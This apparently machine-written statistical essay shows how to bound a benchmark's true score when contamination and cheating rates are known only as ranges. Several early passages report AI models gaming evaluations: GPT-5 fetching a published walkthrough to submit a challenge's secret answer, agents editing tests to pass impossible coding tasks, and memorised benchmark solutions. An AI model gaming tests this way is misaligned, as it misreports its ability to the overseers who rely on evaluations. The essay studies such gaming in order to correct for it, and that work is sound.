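# Bounding the error of a benchmark score when contamination rates are only known as ranges

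## What a benchmark score leaves uncertain

A benchmark for an AI model is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, usually a program, that marks the model's attempt at each task as a pass or a fail. The model's score is the share of tasks it passes, called the observed pass rate, p. People who read the score mostly want to know the true score, θ (theta), which is the share of tasks the model would pass by using the ability the benchmark was meant to test. On a benchmark of software bugs, θ is the share of bugs the model can fix by working out the fix. Copying a fix from the project's later history raises p but not θ.

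p differs from θ partly by chance, because any set of tasks is a limited sample, and partly through contamination, because some passes do not come from the ability. The usual error bar accounts only for the difference due to chance.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model passes 360 of 500 tasks, so p = 0.72. Another 500 tasks of the same sort would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions, and asks how far the observed rate is likely to lie from the rate over the whole pool. For pass/fail marks on n independent questions, the standard error is

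SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.72 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/500), or about 0.020. The 95% sampling interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p, so it runs from about 0.681 to 0.759. If testers repeated this many times with fresh questions, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the pool's pass rate.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of questions like them. The simple standard error formula suits the wider universe but gives too wide an error bar for the fixed set. It can also give too narrow an error bar when many questions share one reading passage, because those questions are not independent. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Many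 published scores have no error bar, although a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is often within the noise, as *evalci* (2026) points out.

Sampling error shrinks with more tasks. Four times as many tasks halve the interval, and 50,000 tasks would narrow it to 0.72 ± 0.004. But this interval is for the pass rate p, which includes spurious passes. If the same fraction of the larger test had leaked, the tester would have a very precise estimate of an inflated number. Even unlimited data would determine p exactly but narrow θ only to a range, which statisticians call partial identification. The sensitivity band is the set of θ values that remain possible as the unknown rates vary over their ranges.

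### Passes without the ability

A spurious success is a pass that does not show the tested ability. The most familiar cause is test problems leaking into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, though none of this was in its input. It even reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". Continuations of this kind recovered 96.3% of HumanEval.

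A model can also find the solution during the test, even when the benchmark is newer than the model. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge, searched it for the secret string that counts as the answer, and submitted that string. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* describes an experiment in which the company Scale AI blocked its test agents from accessing Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%.

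A grader can also accept wrong work. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination as information about the answer reaching the model, in training or during the run, by a route other than the claimed capability. It excludes the gaming of graders because that needs a different remedy, better scoring rather than isolation and a review of transcripts. The distinction is sensible for repairing a benchmark but matters less for correcting a score, since both problems add passes that should not count.

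Three quantities describe how contamination affects a score. The contamination rate, c, is the share of items whose solution was available to the model by a route other than the tested ability. The spurious-success rate, h, is the chance that the model passes a contaminated item it could not otherwise have solved. The false-positive rate, f, is the chance that an item the model cannot truly solve is counted as a pass for any reason. If contamination is the only cause of false positives and is equally common among easy and hard items, then f = c·h. For example, if a quarter of the items are contaminated and h is 0.8, f is 0.20. If the contaminated items are mostly easy ones, f is lower because fewer of the items the model cannot solve are contaminated.

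The term h is easy to forget. A leaked item inflates the score only if the model uses the leak and could not have solved the item without it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of exposure for agents that search the web: a link that reveals the benchmark's name, a page with the question but no answer, and a page with both. Only the third gives the agent the solution, so an auditor who counts all three gets a higher c and should expect a lower h.

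### Three denominators

Evaluators who look for spurious successes publish rates, often under the same word, "cheating", and these rates do not have the same denominator.

Some sources report the percentage of all runs in which a model succeeded by cheating, which we call q. For example, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* lists 4.8% for one cybersecurity benchmark.

Others divide by the number of passes, which gives the unearned share, r. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the integrity gap. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) also reports a per-pass rate. The audit judged 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) on the coding benchmark DeepSWE to be wrong.

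The denominator of f is the set of tasks the model cannot solve. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such a set by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a solution that follows the instructions fails and any pass is spurious. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version.

Converting between the three takes two assumptions: spurious passes fall only on tasks the model cannot solve, and the grader passes everything the model can solve. Every pass is then either earned or spurious, so p = θ + q. Spurious passes are a fraction r of the passes, which gives q = r·p. They are also a fraction f of the tasks the model cannot solve, and those tasks make up 1 − θ of the whole. Hence

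q = r·p = f·(1 − θ)

If f = 0.20 on the 500-task test with p = 0.72, then 0.72 = θ + 0.20 × (1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.52/0.80 = 0.65. The model can therefore solve 325 tasks and cannot solve the other 175. It passes a fifth of those 175 anyway, which is 35, for a total of 360 passes.

| Rate | The 35 spurious passes as a share of | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | all 500 runs | 7% |
| r | the 360 passes | 9.7% |
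| f | the 175 tasks the model cannot solve | 20% |

So 7%, 9.7% and 20% all describe the same amount of cheating, with different denominators. Someone who reads "20% cheating" next to a score of 0.72, with no denominator given, could put the true score at 0.65 (if the figure is f), 0.576 (if it is r) or 0.52 (if it is q). That spread of 13 points is more than three times the sampling margin of 3.9 points.

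The conversion also depends on the model's true score. With f fixed at 0.20, a model whose true score is 0.95 gains 1 point from spurious passes, and about 1% of its passes are unearned. A model with a true score of 0.10 gains 18 points, and 64% of its passes are unearned. A model may therefore have a higher r just because there are more tasks it can't do, and not because it cheats more readily.

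Published figures do not always fit these definitions. Luo and colleagues report 73% for Anthropic's Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, which is 36 of 49 tasks chosen because all the models under comparison had passed them. A task counts if any passing attempt on it was a confirmed exploit, but unearned passes without evidence of deliberate exploitation do not count, so the figure is close to r but not the same. The 76% from ImpossibleBench is also not f for ordinary SWE-bench, because the agents could read and edit the tests, and hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. One quick check is that p can never be smaller than f when both assumptions hold, so a model with f = 0.76 should not score as low as 0.72.

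The assumption about where spurious passes fall can fail too. An agent may copy a fix for a bug it could have fixed unaided. An auditor who reads the transcript will rightly call that pass unearned, but subtracting it pushes the corrected score below θ. The "Anti-Hack" score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* subtracts such passes by design, because it marks every detected leaked item wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops from 100 to 3.66 on HumanEval, which is the share of the test that the probe did not recover. That score is acceptable as a floor for the model's ability but implausibly low as an estimate of it.

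### Why the rates come as ranges

A tester sees only the spurious successes that a detector catches. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to search transcripts for attempted cheating. It describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Hamin and Edelman also mark their percentages as lower bounds. Setting an upper bound on the rate requires an argument beyond the detection count.

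Detection also depends on what counts as a match. The rule makes little difference for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on the science quiz OpenBookQA, where 89.0% of the items count as leaked if reproducing the question is enough and 85.4% if the options and the answer must match too. For MiMo-V2.5-Base on the commonsense test PIQA, the stricter rule lowers the rate from 4.7% to zero. The training data may still contain the test, since zero means only that the probe found nothing. Outsiders can check even less with closed models, so Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as a valid entry on their disclosure form and think it is often the truthful one.

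People also disagree about whether a pass was earned, even when they have the full transcript. In the Scale AI study, two authors independently labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on 34. Luo and colleagues report that the same person was the harsher judge in all five disagreements, so the two authors' values of r differed by about 13 percentage points.

Borrowing a rate from another experiment does not remove this uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. Anyone who borrows a rate from a different test set-up should allow for changes that large, and will often have to state f as a range such as "between 0 and 0.20".

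### Which end is conservative

If f can be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, the model that scored 0.72 has a true score between 0.65 and 0.72. The cautious end of this range depends on the decision. A company that wants to claim its model solves at least 70% of such tasks should use the lower end, and 0.65 is too low to support the claim. A safety team that wants to show a model stays below 70% on tasks that would help an attacker should use the upper end, which is above its limit. Either claim might have succeeded if it had been tested against the opposite end of the range.

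The Anti-Hack score is conservative because it withholds credit, which is right for a leaderboard. In a safety case, the same rule would be reckless because it could make a capable model look harmless. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether cheating counted as failure or success (METR, 2026). In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capability, reasoning that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks.

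Even the upper end can be too low. Setting it at p assumes that the test gives the model credit for everything it can do, and some tests do not. Zhu and colleagues mention that in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, limits on how often agents could access the websites stopped them from completing tasks. If a test has faults like this, θ can be higher than p, and a safety team that uses p as its worst case will have set it too low.

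## A 500-question test with a known range of leaked questions

The model from the earlier example passed 360 of 500 tasks, so p = 0.72. Suppose auditors have looked for leaks and can justify only ranges for two rates. Between 5% and 20% of the tasks leaked (0.05 ≤ c ≤ 0.20), and the model passes between 80% and 100% of the leaked tasks that it could not otherwise have solved (0.80 ≤ h ≤ 1.00). To exclude sampling error, we treat 0.72 as exact, as if the test had an unlimited supply of tasks with the same rates.

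### From the observed score to the true score

The observed score is the true score plus the spurious passes, which are a fraction f of the tasks the model cannot solve. If leaks are the only source of spurious passes and are equally common among easy and hard tasks, f = c·h, so

p = θ + c·h·(1 − θ)

and solving for θ,

θ = (p − c·h)/(1 − c·h)

The equation is easier to follow if one counts failures. The model fails a task only if it cannot solve it and gets no pass from a leak, so

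1 − p = (1 − θ)(1 − c·h)

The model fails 140 questions. If c·h = 0.20, those are 80% of the questions it cannot solve, so there are again 175 such questions and θ = 0.65. If c·h = 0.04, they are 96%, so there are about 146 such questions and θ = 0.708.

θ depends on c and h only through their product. A test with 10% of its tasks leaked and every leak exploited has the same θ, 0.689, as a test with 12.5% leaked and 80% of the leaks exploited. Auditors therefore don't need to estimate c and h separately, as long as they can bound their product.

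Raising either rate raises the product, which lowers θ. The highest possible θ therefore comes from the lowest c and h, and the lowest θ from the highest c and h. These extremes always lie at corners of the rectangle of allowed pairs, so there is no need to check the values in between. Here the corners give a sensitivity band from 0.650 to 0.708.

| c | h = 0.80 | h = 0.90 | h = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
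| 0.05 | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.705 |
| 0.10 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.689 |
| 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.671 |
| 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.659 | 0.650 |
| 0.80 (outside the range) | 0.222 | 0 | impossible |

Within the range, θ varies much more with c (the rows) than with h (the columns). If the auditors learned that h was exactly 0.90, the band would shrink from 5.8 points to 4.8, whereas learning that c was exactly 0.10 would shrink it to 0.7. With these ranges, further work on how many tasks leaked would therefore be far more useful than work on how well the model exploits them.

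For fixed ranges of c and h, the width is also proportional to the failure rate, 1 − p. A model that scored 0.30 on the same test fails 2.5 times as many questions, so its band is 2.5 times as wide, running from 0.125 to 0.271. An audit that is precise enough for a strong model can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one.

### Pairs that the score rules out

The last row of the table is well outside the auditors' range, though leak rates that high occur, as with ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on HumanEval. If 80% of the tasks had leaked and the model exploited every leak, it would pass at least 80% of the tasks even with no ability. It passed 72%, so this pair of rates cannot be right, and the formula gives a true score of −0.40, which is impossible. In general, a pair is possible only if c·h is at most p.

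Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, found the same structure in medical prediction. In their model, noise replaces the information in a share α of patient records, and τ measures how well the uncorrupted information separates sick patients from healthy ones. The best accuracy any predictor can reach determines only the product (1 − α)τ. If that accuracy is 0.85, the product is 0.70, and because τ cannot exceed 1, α can be anything from 0 to 0.30. They stress that 0.30 is the largest compatible value, not an estimate of the noise rate. On the 500-task test, the product (1 − θ)(1 − f) is 0.28, so the same argument caps f at 0.72, which is likewise an upper limit and not an estimate of how much cheating took place.

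For p = 0.72, every pair of c and h in the auditors' ranges is possible, because c·h never exceeds 0.20. A weak model's score can rule out part of the range for c. If another model scores 0.15 on this test and the same ranges apply, c cannot exceed 0.15/0.80, or 0.1875, because h is at least 0.80. The band for θ then runs from 0 to 0.115.

If the score were 0.03, no pair would survive, since even the lowest rates would produce a pass rate of 0.04. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, reads an empty set of this kind as a refutation: at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. Either a range is wrong for this model or leaks are rarer among the tasks it cannot solve. (On a real test, a narrow miss could also be sampling error.)

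### When the pass rate covers all leaked tasks

Auditors often cannot measure h, because they do not know which leaked tasks the model could have solved unaided. They can more easily take all the tasks they know to have leaked and count how many the model passed. Call this pass rate s. It includes leaked tasks that the model could have solved anyway, so it needs a different equation. If leaks are unrelated to difficulty, the model passes a share θ of the clean tasks, and the observed score is a weighted average:

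p = (1 − c)·θ + c·s

which gives

θ = (p − c·s)/(1 − c)

The two equations agree when s = θ + h(1 − θ), that is, when the model passes all the leaked tasks it can solve and a share h of the others.

With s between 0.80 and 1.00 and c between 0.05 and 0.20 as before, the four corners are as follows.

| | s = 0.80 | s = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| c = 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.650 |

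The band is now 0.650 to 0.716. The lower end has not moved, because a model that passes every leaked task has both s = 1 and h = 1. The upper end is higher because s = 0.80 means a much weaker effect than h = 0.80. At θ = 0.716, an s of 0.80 corresponds to an h of only about 0.30, so the model would have earned most of its passes on leaked tasks anyway. Someone who measured s = 0.80 and used it as h in the first equation would get 0.667 instead of 0.700 at c = 0.20, an error of more than 3 points.

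A higher s always lowers θ. A larger c lowers θ when s is above p, because more of the score then came from tasks on which the model did better than its average, and raises θ when s is below p. If the range for s started at 0.60, for example, the upper end of the band would come from the *highest* contamination rate, 0.20, and would be 0.75, above the observed score. It is safest to compute θ for all four combinations of the endpoints of c and s and take the smallest and largest results.

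The auditors should also be suspicious if s is below p. If leaks only help the model, and easy and hard tasks are equally likely to leak, the model must do at least as well on leaked tasks as on clean ones, so s cannot be lower than p. When it is lower, either the leaks hurt the model or the leaked tasks are harder than the rest (or, on a real test, the auditors checked too few tasks). If the leaked tasks are harder, the equation no longer applies, because it treats the clean tasks as a fair sample of the whole test.

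This equation can also produce a true score above 1. For example, it gives 1.025 for a model with p = 0.98, c = 0.20 and s = 0.80. Those values of c and s can't both be correct for this model. They imply that it failed a fifth of the leaked questions, which is 4% of the test, but it failed only 2% of the whole test.

### Bounds from a cap on the number of leaks

Both equations assume that leaks are unrelated to difficulty, and the first also assumes that a leak never turns a pass into a failure. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) shows what can still be inferred without either assumption. The journal version is *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995).

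In Horowitz and Manski's set-up, each observation is either correct or a possible error, and the analyst cannot tell which. The analyst knows only a cap, λ (lambda), on the share of possible errors. On a benchmark, the possible errors are the marks on leaked tasks, and nothing restricts what those marks are. Horowitz and Manski distinguish two cases by whether the errors are related to the true values.

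If they are unrelated, the case is "contaminated sampling", and θ lies in

[(p − λ)/(1 − λ), p/(1 − λ)]

If they may be related, it is "corrupted sampling", and θ lies in

[p − λ, p + λ]

Intervals are cut off at 0 and 1. The names can confuse readers from AI, where any leak counts as contamination, whichever tasks it affects. Here, leaks that concentrate on hard tasks count as corrupted sampling.

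With λ = 0.20, as many as 100 of the 500 tasks leaked. If 100 did, 400 are clean. The model passed 360 tasks, but nobody knows how many of those were leaked. If it passed all 100 leaked tasks, it passed 260 of the 400 clean ones, or 65%. If it passed none of the leaked tasks, it passed 360 of the clean ones, or 90%. When leaks are unrelated to difficulty, the clean tasks are representative, so θ is between 0.65 and 0.90.

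When leaks may depend on difficulty, results on the clean tasks can't be used to estimate how many of the other 100 the model could have solved without the leak. The lowest possible θ is 260/500 = 0.52, if the model passed 260 clean tasks and could have solved none of the leaked ones. The highest is 460/500 = 0.92, if it passed 360 clean tasks and failed all 100 leaked ones but could have solved them.

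Horowitz and Manski prove that these intervals are tight because each value inside is the true score under some pattern of errors that fits the data. No calculation can therefore narrow them without further information. They also show how large λ can get before a bound becomes uninformative. For p = 0.72, both upper bounds reach 1 when λ reaches 0.28, and both lower bounds reach 0 when λ reaches 0.72.

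Their own example is the US income distribution in 1989. The Census Bureau surveyed 60,000 households, but 4.5% gave no interview and some others gave incomplete answers, so the bureau imputed the missing incomes. Horowitz and Manski calculated that imputed data could affect at most 12.1% of households. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had an income below $30,000. If the missing households were like the rest, the share that would have reported such an income was between 44.8% and 58.6%. If they could differ in any way, it was between 39.4% and 63.6%. Here λ came from counting the missing data. A benchmark auditor usually has less information, because leaked tasks are not labelled.

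Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys later extensions of the method to cases where analysts can verify part of the data, including studies of school performance in which some students' recorded test scores may be invalid. This is close to the benchmark problem, with students in place of tasks.

### What each assumption buys

The widest of these intervals, 0.52 to 0.92, covers 40 points, while the band from the first equation covers fewer than 6. Adding the assumptions in stages shows which of them account for the difference.

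| Assumptions | Band for θ | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% of tasks leaked | 0.52 to 0.92 | 40 |
| The same, and leaks are unrelated to difficulty | 0.65 to 0.90 | 25 |
| At most 20% leaked, and leaks never hurt | 0.52 to 0.72 | 20 |
| At most 20% leaked, unrelated to difficulty, never hurt | 0.65 to 0.72 | 7 |
| The same, with c at least 0.05 and s at least 0.80 | 0.650 to 0.716 | 6.6 |
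| The same, with c at least 0.05 and h at least 0.80 | 0.650 to 0.708 | 5.8 |

"Leaks never hurt" means the model still passes any leaked task it could have solved without the leak. Any difference between p and θ then comes from spurious successes, so θ cannot exceed p. This assumption lowers the upper bound on θ to 0.72 and does not change the lower bound.

Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, write assumptions of this kind as linear constraints. For a benchmark, let a be the share of tasks that the model passes but cannot solve, and b the share that it can solve but fails. Then θ = p − a + b. If p = 0.72 and errors are capped at a + b ≤ 0.20, θ can be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.92. If the only errors are passes on tasks the model cannot solve, then b = 0 and the upper limit falls to 0.72. The method can handle many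 such constraints at once by using a linear program (a standard optimisation routine) to find the smallest and largest θ that satisfy them all.

Finkelstein and colleagues cap the share of wrong marks, while Horowitz and Manski cap the share of observations that might be wrong. The difference doesn't matter here, because *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, cites a proof by Molinari that the two caps are equivalent if the analyst assumes nothing else about the errors.

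Assuming that leakage is independent of difficulty mainly raises the lower end, because it lets the tester use clean tasks to estimate what the model could have done on leaked ones. If we also assume that leaks never hurt, independence moves the lower end from 0.52 to 0.65 and doesn't affect the upper end. The lower limits on c and h then reduce the upper end slightly, from 0.72 to 0.708, because they guarantee that some passes were spurious.

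That guarantee also assumes that leaks are independent of difficulty. Suppose the auditors keep their ranges for c and h but drop this assumption. The leaked tasks could all be ones the model can solve, so no pass is spurious and θ = 0.72. Or 100 leaked tasks could all be ones it cannot solve, and if it passed every one, θ = 0.52. The band is therefore 0.52 to 0.72, the same as it would be with no lower limits. Those limits narrow the band only if the auditors also know something about which tasks leaked.

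The assumption that leaks never hurt seems much easier to defend than the other one. It can fail when a model has memorised an outdated fix that the current tests reject, but might have worked out a correct one without that memory. For θ to be near 0.92, though, the model would have to fail about 100 leaked tasks that it could have solved, and it is hard to think of a realistic way for that to happen.

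Independence is more doubtful. Difficult tasks may attract more published walkthroughs, which would push θ below 0.65. Or the leaked tasks may be old, famous and easy, which would put θ closer to 0.72. Both are plausible, and we can't tell which is true from the pass rate alone. A tester who reports 0.65 as the worst case is therefore assuming independence, which raises the worst case by 13 points.

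The Anti-Hack score for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on HumanEval does not rely on this assumption. It equals the lower bound p − λ, with p = 1 and λ = 0.963. If leaks never lower a score, the upper bound is the observed score of 1, so the band runs from 0.037 to 1, nearly the whole scale.

### Are worst-case bounds too wide?

Critics have long complained that bounds of this kind are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran used them for missing survey answers in 1953 and gave them up for that reason. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, call worst-case bounds "overly conservative" for most applied problems, because they allow for patterns of missing data that most researchers would find implausible. This objection fairly applies to the 0.92 above.

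Manski's reply starts from what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, that inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. Bounds from weak assumptions give researchers who disagree about stronger ones a "domain of consensus", and the width of the bounds shows how much the data alone leave uncertain. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) still defends this position and uses "incredible certitude" to describe the alternative, exact results that rest on assumptions nobody can support. On the 500-question test, a sceptic who thinks leaks target hard questions and a developer who thinks they target easy ones can both accept 0.52 to 0.72, but only one of them can accept a point estimate.

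Horowitz and Manski rejected the argument that a single figure, here 0.72, is preferable because it does not require anyone to name a maximum error rate, which in this case is the maximum leak rate. Nobody can say how far the figure might be from the truth without that maximum, and once it is set, the bounds already contain all the information the figure could provide.

This seems right, but it doesn't help a reader who finds 0.52 to 0.72 too wide and full independence too strong. Kline and Santos suggest reporting results for a range of assumptions between the two extremes. In one reading of their approach, a fraction k of the missing cases can take the least favourable values, while the rest resemble the observed cases. For a benchmark, this means that a fraction k of the leaked tasks could all be ones the model cannot solve, while the other leaked tasks are as hard as the clean ones. If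 leaks never hurt and at most 20% of the tasks leaked, the lower end of the band is 0.65 − 0.13k, which is about 0.618 for k = 0.25 and 0.585 for k = 0.5.

They also recommend reporting the breakdown point, which is how far an assumption can fail before a conclusion no longer follows. For example, if leaks are unrelated to difficulty, the conclusion that the model can solve at least half of the tasks follows until 44% of the tasks may have leaked. If leaks may depend on difficulty, it follows only until 22% may have leaked. Readers can compare those figures with their own view of the leak rate without agreeing on a single best estimate.

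Kline and Santos studied US wage data in which about a quarter of weekly earnings were missing. They found that the rise in the returns to schooling during the 1980s was fairly robust to different assumptions about the missing data, except among the lowest earners, while changes during the 1990s were very sensitive to them. For one year, 1973, they could check the independence assumption directly because tax records showed what some non-respondents had earned. The assumption failed because people with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to have missing data. This evidence is about surveys, not benchmarks, but it is a reason not to assume independence merely because it simplifies the algebra.

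Wide bounds can also be enough for a decision. In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study choices between an old policy and a new one, and apply their results to yes/no outcomes with the errors that Horowitz and Manski described. When sampling noise is negligible, they recommend a rule from Manski's earlier work that minimises the largest possible regret, which is the loss from not making the best choice. If the new policy's gain per case lies between −L and U, the rule is to apply that policy to a share U/(U + L) of cases.

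Suppose a company breaks even on using the model when θ = 0.70, and gains or loses in proportion to how far θ is above or below that. With the band 0.650 to 0.708, the most it could gain is 0.0083 and the most it could lose is 0.05, so the rule would give the model one seventh of the work. Without the assumption that leaks are independent of difficulty, the band widens to 0.52 to 0.72, but the model's share falls only to a tenth. If the company also dropped the assumption that leaks never hurt, the band would be 0.52 to 0.92 and the share would jump to 55%.

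## Adding sampling error to the 500-question test

The band from 0.650 to 0.708 is calculated by treating the observed score of 0.72 as exact. On a test of 500 tasks, the 95% sampling interval around that score runs from 0.681 to 0.759. The tester wants to combine these two ranges into one.

### Why the overlap is wrong

Keeping only the values that lie in both ranges, 0.681 to 0.708, understates the uncertainty. That interval is narrower than either range, even though it should account for both sources of error. It also excludes 0.65, which the auditors' ranges allow. If 20% of the tasks leaked and a model with a true score of 0.65 exploited every leak, it would score 0.72 on average, which matches the observed score.

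The sampling interval is for p, which includes the spurious passes, and the band is for θ. A θ of 0.65 is consistent with a sampling interval that starts at 0.681 because the corresponding p is 0.72.

The error is large. Suppose θ is 0.65, with leaks at the top of the range, and testers repeat the exercise many times with 500 fresh tasks each time. The overlap would contain 0.65 in only about 7% of the repeats. Even the band alone, with no allowance for sampling error, would contain it about half the time.

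### Putting the sampling interval through the score equation

The valid method converts the sampling interval from p to θ with the score equation, θ = (p − c·h)/(1 − c·h). The lowest plausible p goes with the largest c·h, and the highest plausible p with the smallest:

lower end = (0.681 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.601

upper end = (0.759 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04) = 0.749

Whenever the sampling interval contains the pool's pass rate, the interval from 0.601 to 0.749 contains the true score for every pair of c and h in the ranges. It therefore also has 95% coverage, provided the ranges are right and leaks are unrelated to difficulty.

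Simply adding the sampling margin of 3.9 points to each end of the band would not be quite enough. At the lower end, the equation divides by 0.80, so an error of one point in p becomes an error of 1.25 points in θ, and the margin grows to 4.9 points. (At the upper end it is 4.1.)

The other score equation uses the pass rate s on all leaked tasks. With that equation, the worst corner can change as p changes, so the tester should check all four corners at both ends of the sampling interval.

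### Covering the band or the true score

The interval from 0.601 to 0.749 contains the entire band in 95% of repeats. Many readers only need an interval that contains the true score, which can be shorter, as Imbens and Manski (2004) showed in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*.

They argue that the true score can be close to only one end of a wide band. If θ is at the lower end, 0.650, the interval misses it when sampling error makes the observed score too high. It misses on the other side only if sampling error makes the observed score so low that even the upper limit falls below 0.650, which almost never happens. The tester can therefore allow a 5% risk at each end instead of 2.5%, which reduces the margin from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645.

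For bands of any width, Imbens and Manski choose the multiplier C that solves

Φ(C + Δ/SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, Δ is the estimated width of the band, and SE is the larger of the standard errors of its two ends. In the example, Δ is 0.058 and the standard errors are 0.0251 at the lower end and 0.0209 at the upper end. The band is thus 2.3 standard errors wide, and C is 1.645 to three decimals. The interval for the true score is

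0.650 − 1.645 × 0.0251 = 0.609 to 0.708 + 1.645 × 0.0209 = 0.743

Putting a 90% sampling interval for p through the score equation gives the same answer.

The table shows how both intervals change with the number of tasks when the score stays at 0.72.

| Tasks | 95% interval for the whole band | 95% interval for the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.540 to 0.800 | 0.556 to 0.787 |
| 500 | 0.601 to 0.749 | 0.609 to 0.743 |
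| 2,000 | 0.625 to 0.729 | 0.629 to 0.726 |
| 50,000 | 0.645 to 0.712 | 0.646 to 0.712 |
| Unlimited | 0.650 to 0.708 | 0.650 to 0.708 |

Increasing the test from 500 tasks to 2,000 narrows either interval by about 4 points. Increasing it from 2,000 to 50,000 narrows the interval by at most another 4 points, at 25 times the cost, and 5.8 points of width remain however many tasks are added. Once the test has 2,000 tasks, the money is better spent on finding out how many of them leaked.

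The wider interval is sometimes the better choice. Molinari cites an argument by Henry and Onatski that a policymaker who wants decisions to hold up in the worst case may prefer to cover the whole band. She also points out that some quantities have no single true value, as when survey respondents give their beliefs about future events as ranges because they have nothing more precise in mind. A model does have one true score on a benchmark, but a report may let readers choose their own c and h from the ranges. If the interval is meant to contain the answer for all of them at once, it has to be the wider one. Here the wider interval is only 1.4 points longer in total, so a tester who is unsure which to use loses little precision by reporting 0.601 to 0.749.

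### When the band is nearly a point

The multiplier of 1.645 works only when the band is wide compared with the sampling error. Suppose the auditors learn that c is exactly 0.10, which shrinks the band to between 0.689 and 0.696. The band is then only 0.3 standard errors wide, so sampling error can make the interval miss the true score on either side. With a multiplier of 1.645, the interval would contain the true score only about 92% of the time, and only 90% if the band had zero width. For this band, Imbens and Manski's equation raises the multiplier C to 1.83, and the interval becomes 0.648 to 0.736.

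Without this adjustment, a tester who knew less could report a shorter interval. A tester who knew c and h exactly would use 1.96 standard errors, while one who knew them only to within very narrow ranges would use 1.645. Imbens and Manski introduced their equation to prevent this.

Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found a gap in their proof. It assumes that when the true band is nearly a point, its width can be estimated much more accurately than the location of its ends. This can fail when the two ends come from different data. When the estimated width is below a small threshold, Stoye's correction, set out in a 2007 draft of the same paper, chooses the multiplier as if the band were a single point, which brings it back to about 1.96.

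The 500-question test does not need the correction because both ends of its band come from the same p, and the upper end can never fall below the lower one. Stoye (2020) explains in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* that Imbens and Manski's interval is generally valid in such cases, and urges users to check whether the ends are ordered this way before they see any data.

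The check matters when a tester combines separate tests. Suppose the lower end, 0.650, comes from the 500 tasks as before, but the upper end comes from a second test of 300 similar tasks, on which the model passes 58%. If leaks never hurt, θ cannot exceed the second test's pass rate, so the estimated upper end is 0.58, below the lower end. Moving each end outward by 1.645 standard errors gives an interval from 0.609 to 0.627. This interval is narrow only because the two tests disagree, so its width is not a sign of precision. More than 20% of the first test may have leaked, or the second test may be harder.

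For two independent estimates like these, Stoye's 2020 method adds a second interval. It averages the two ends, giving more weight to the one with the smaller standard error, and extends 1.96 standard errors of that average to either side. The final interval covers everything in either interval. In this example it runs from 0.580 to 0.654, four times as wide as the misleading one. If one of the assumptions is false, though, the interval is centred on a compromise between the tests, and it isn't clear that this number is useful. Because the ends cross here, I would look for a false assumption before using the interval.

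### When an intersection is valid

Cutting an interval off at limits that are certain does not reduce its coverage. For example, a true score must lie between 0 and 1, so cutting the interval off at those limits never removes the true score. The band from 0.650 to 0.708 is not certain in this way, because the tester calculated it from the observed score and it would move if the test were repeated.

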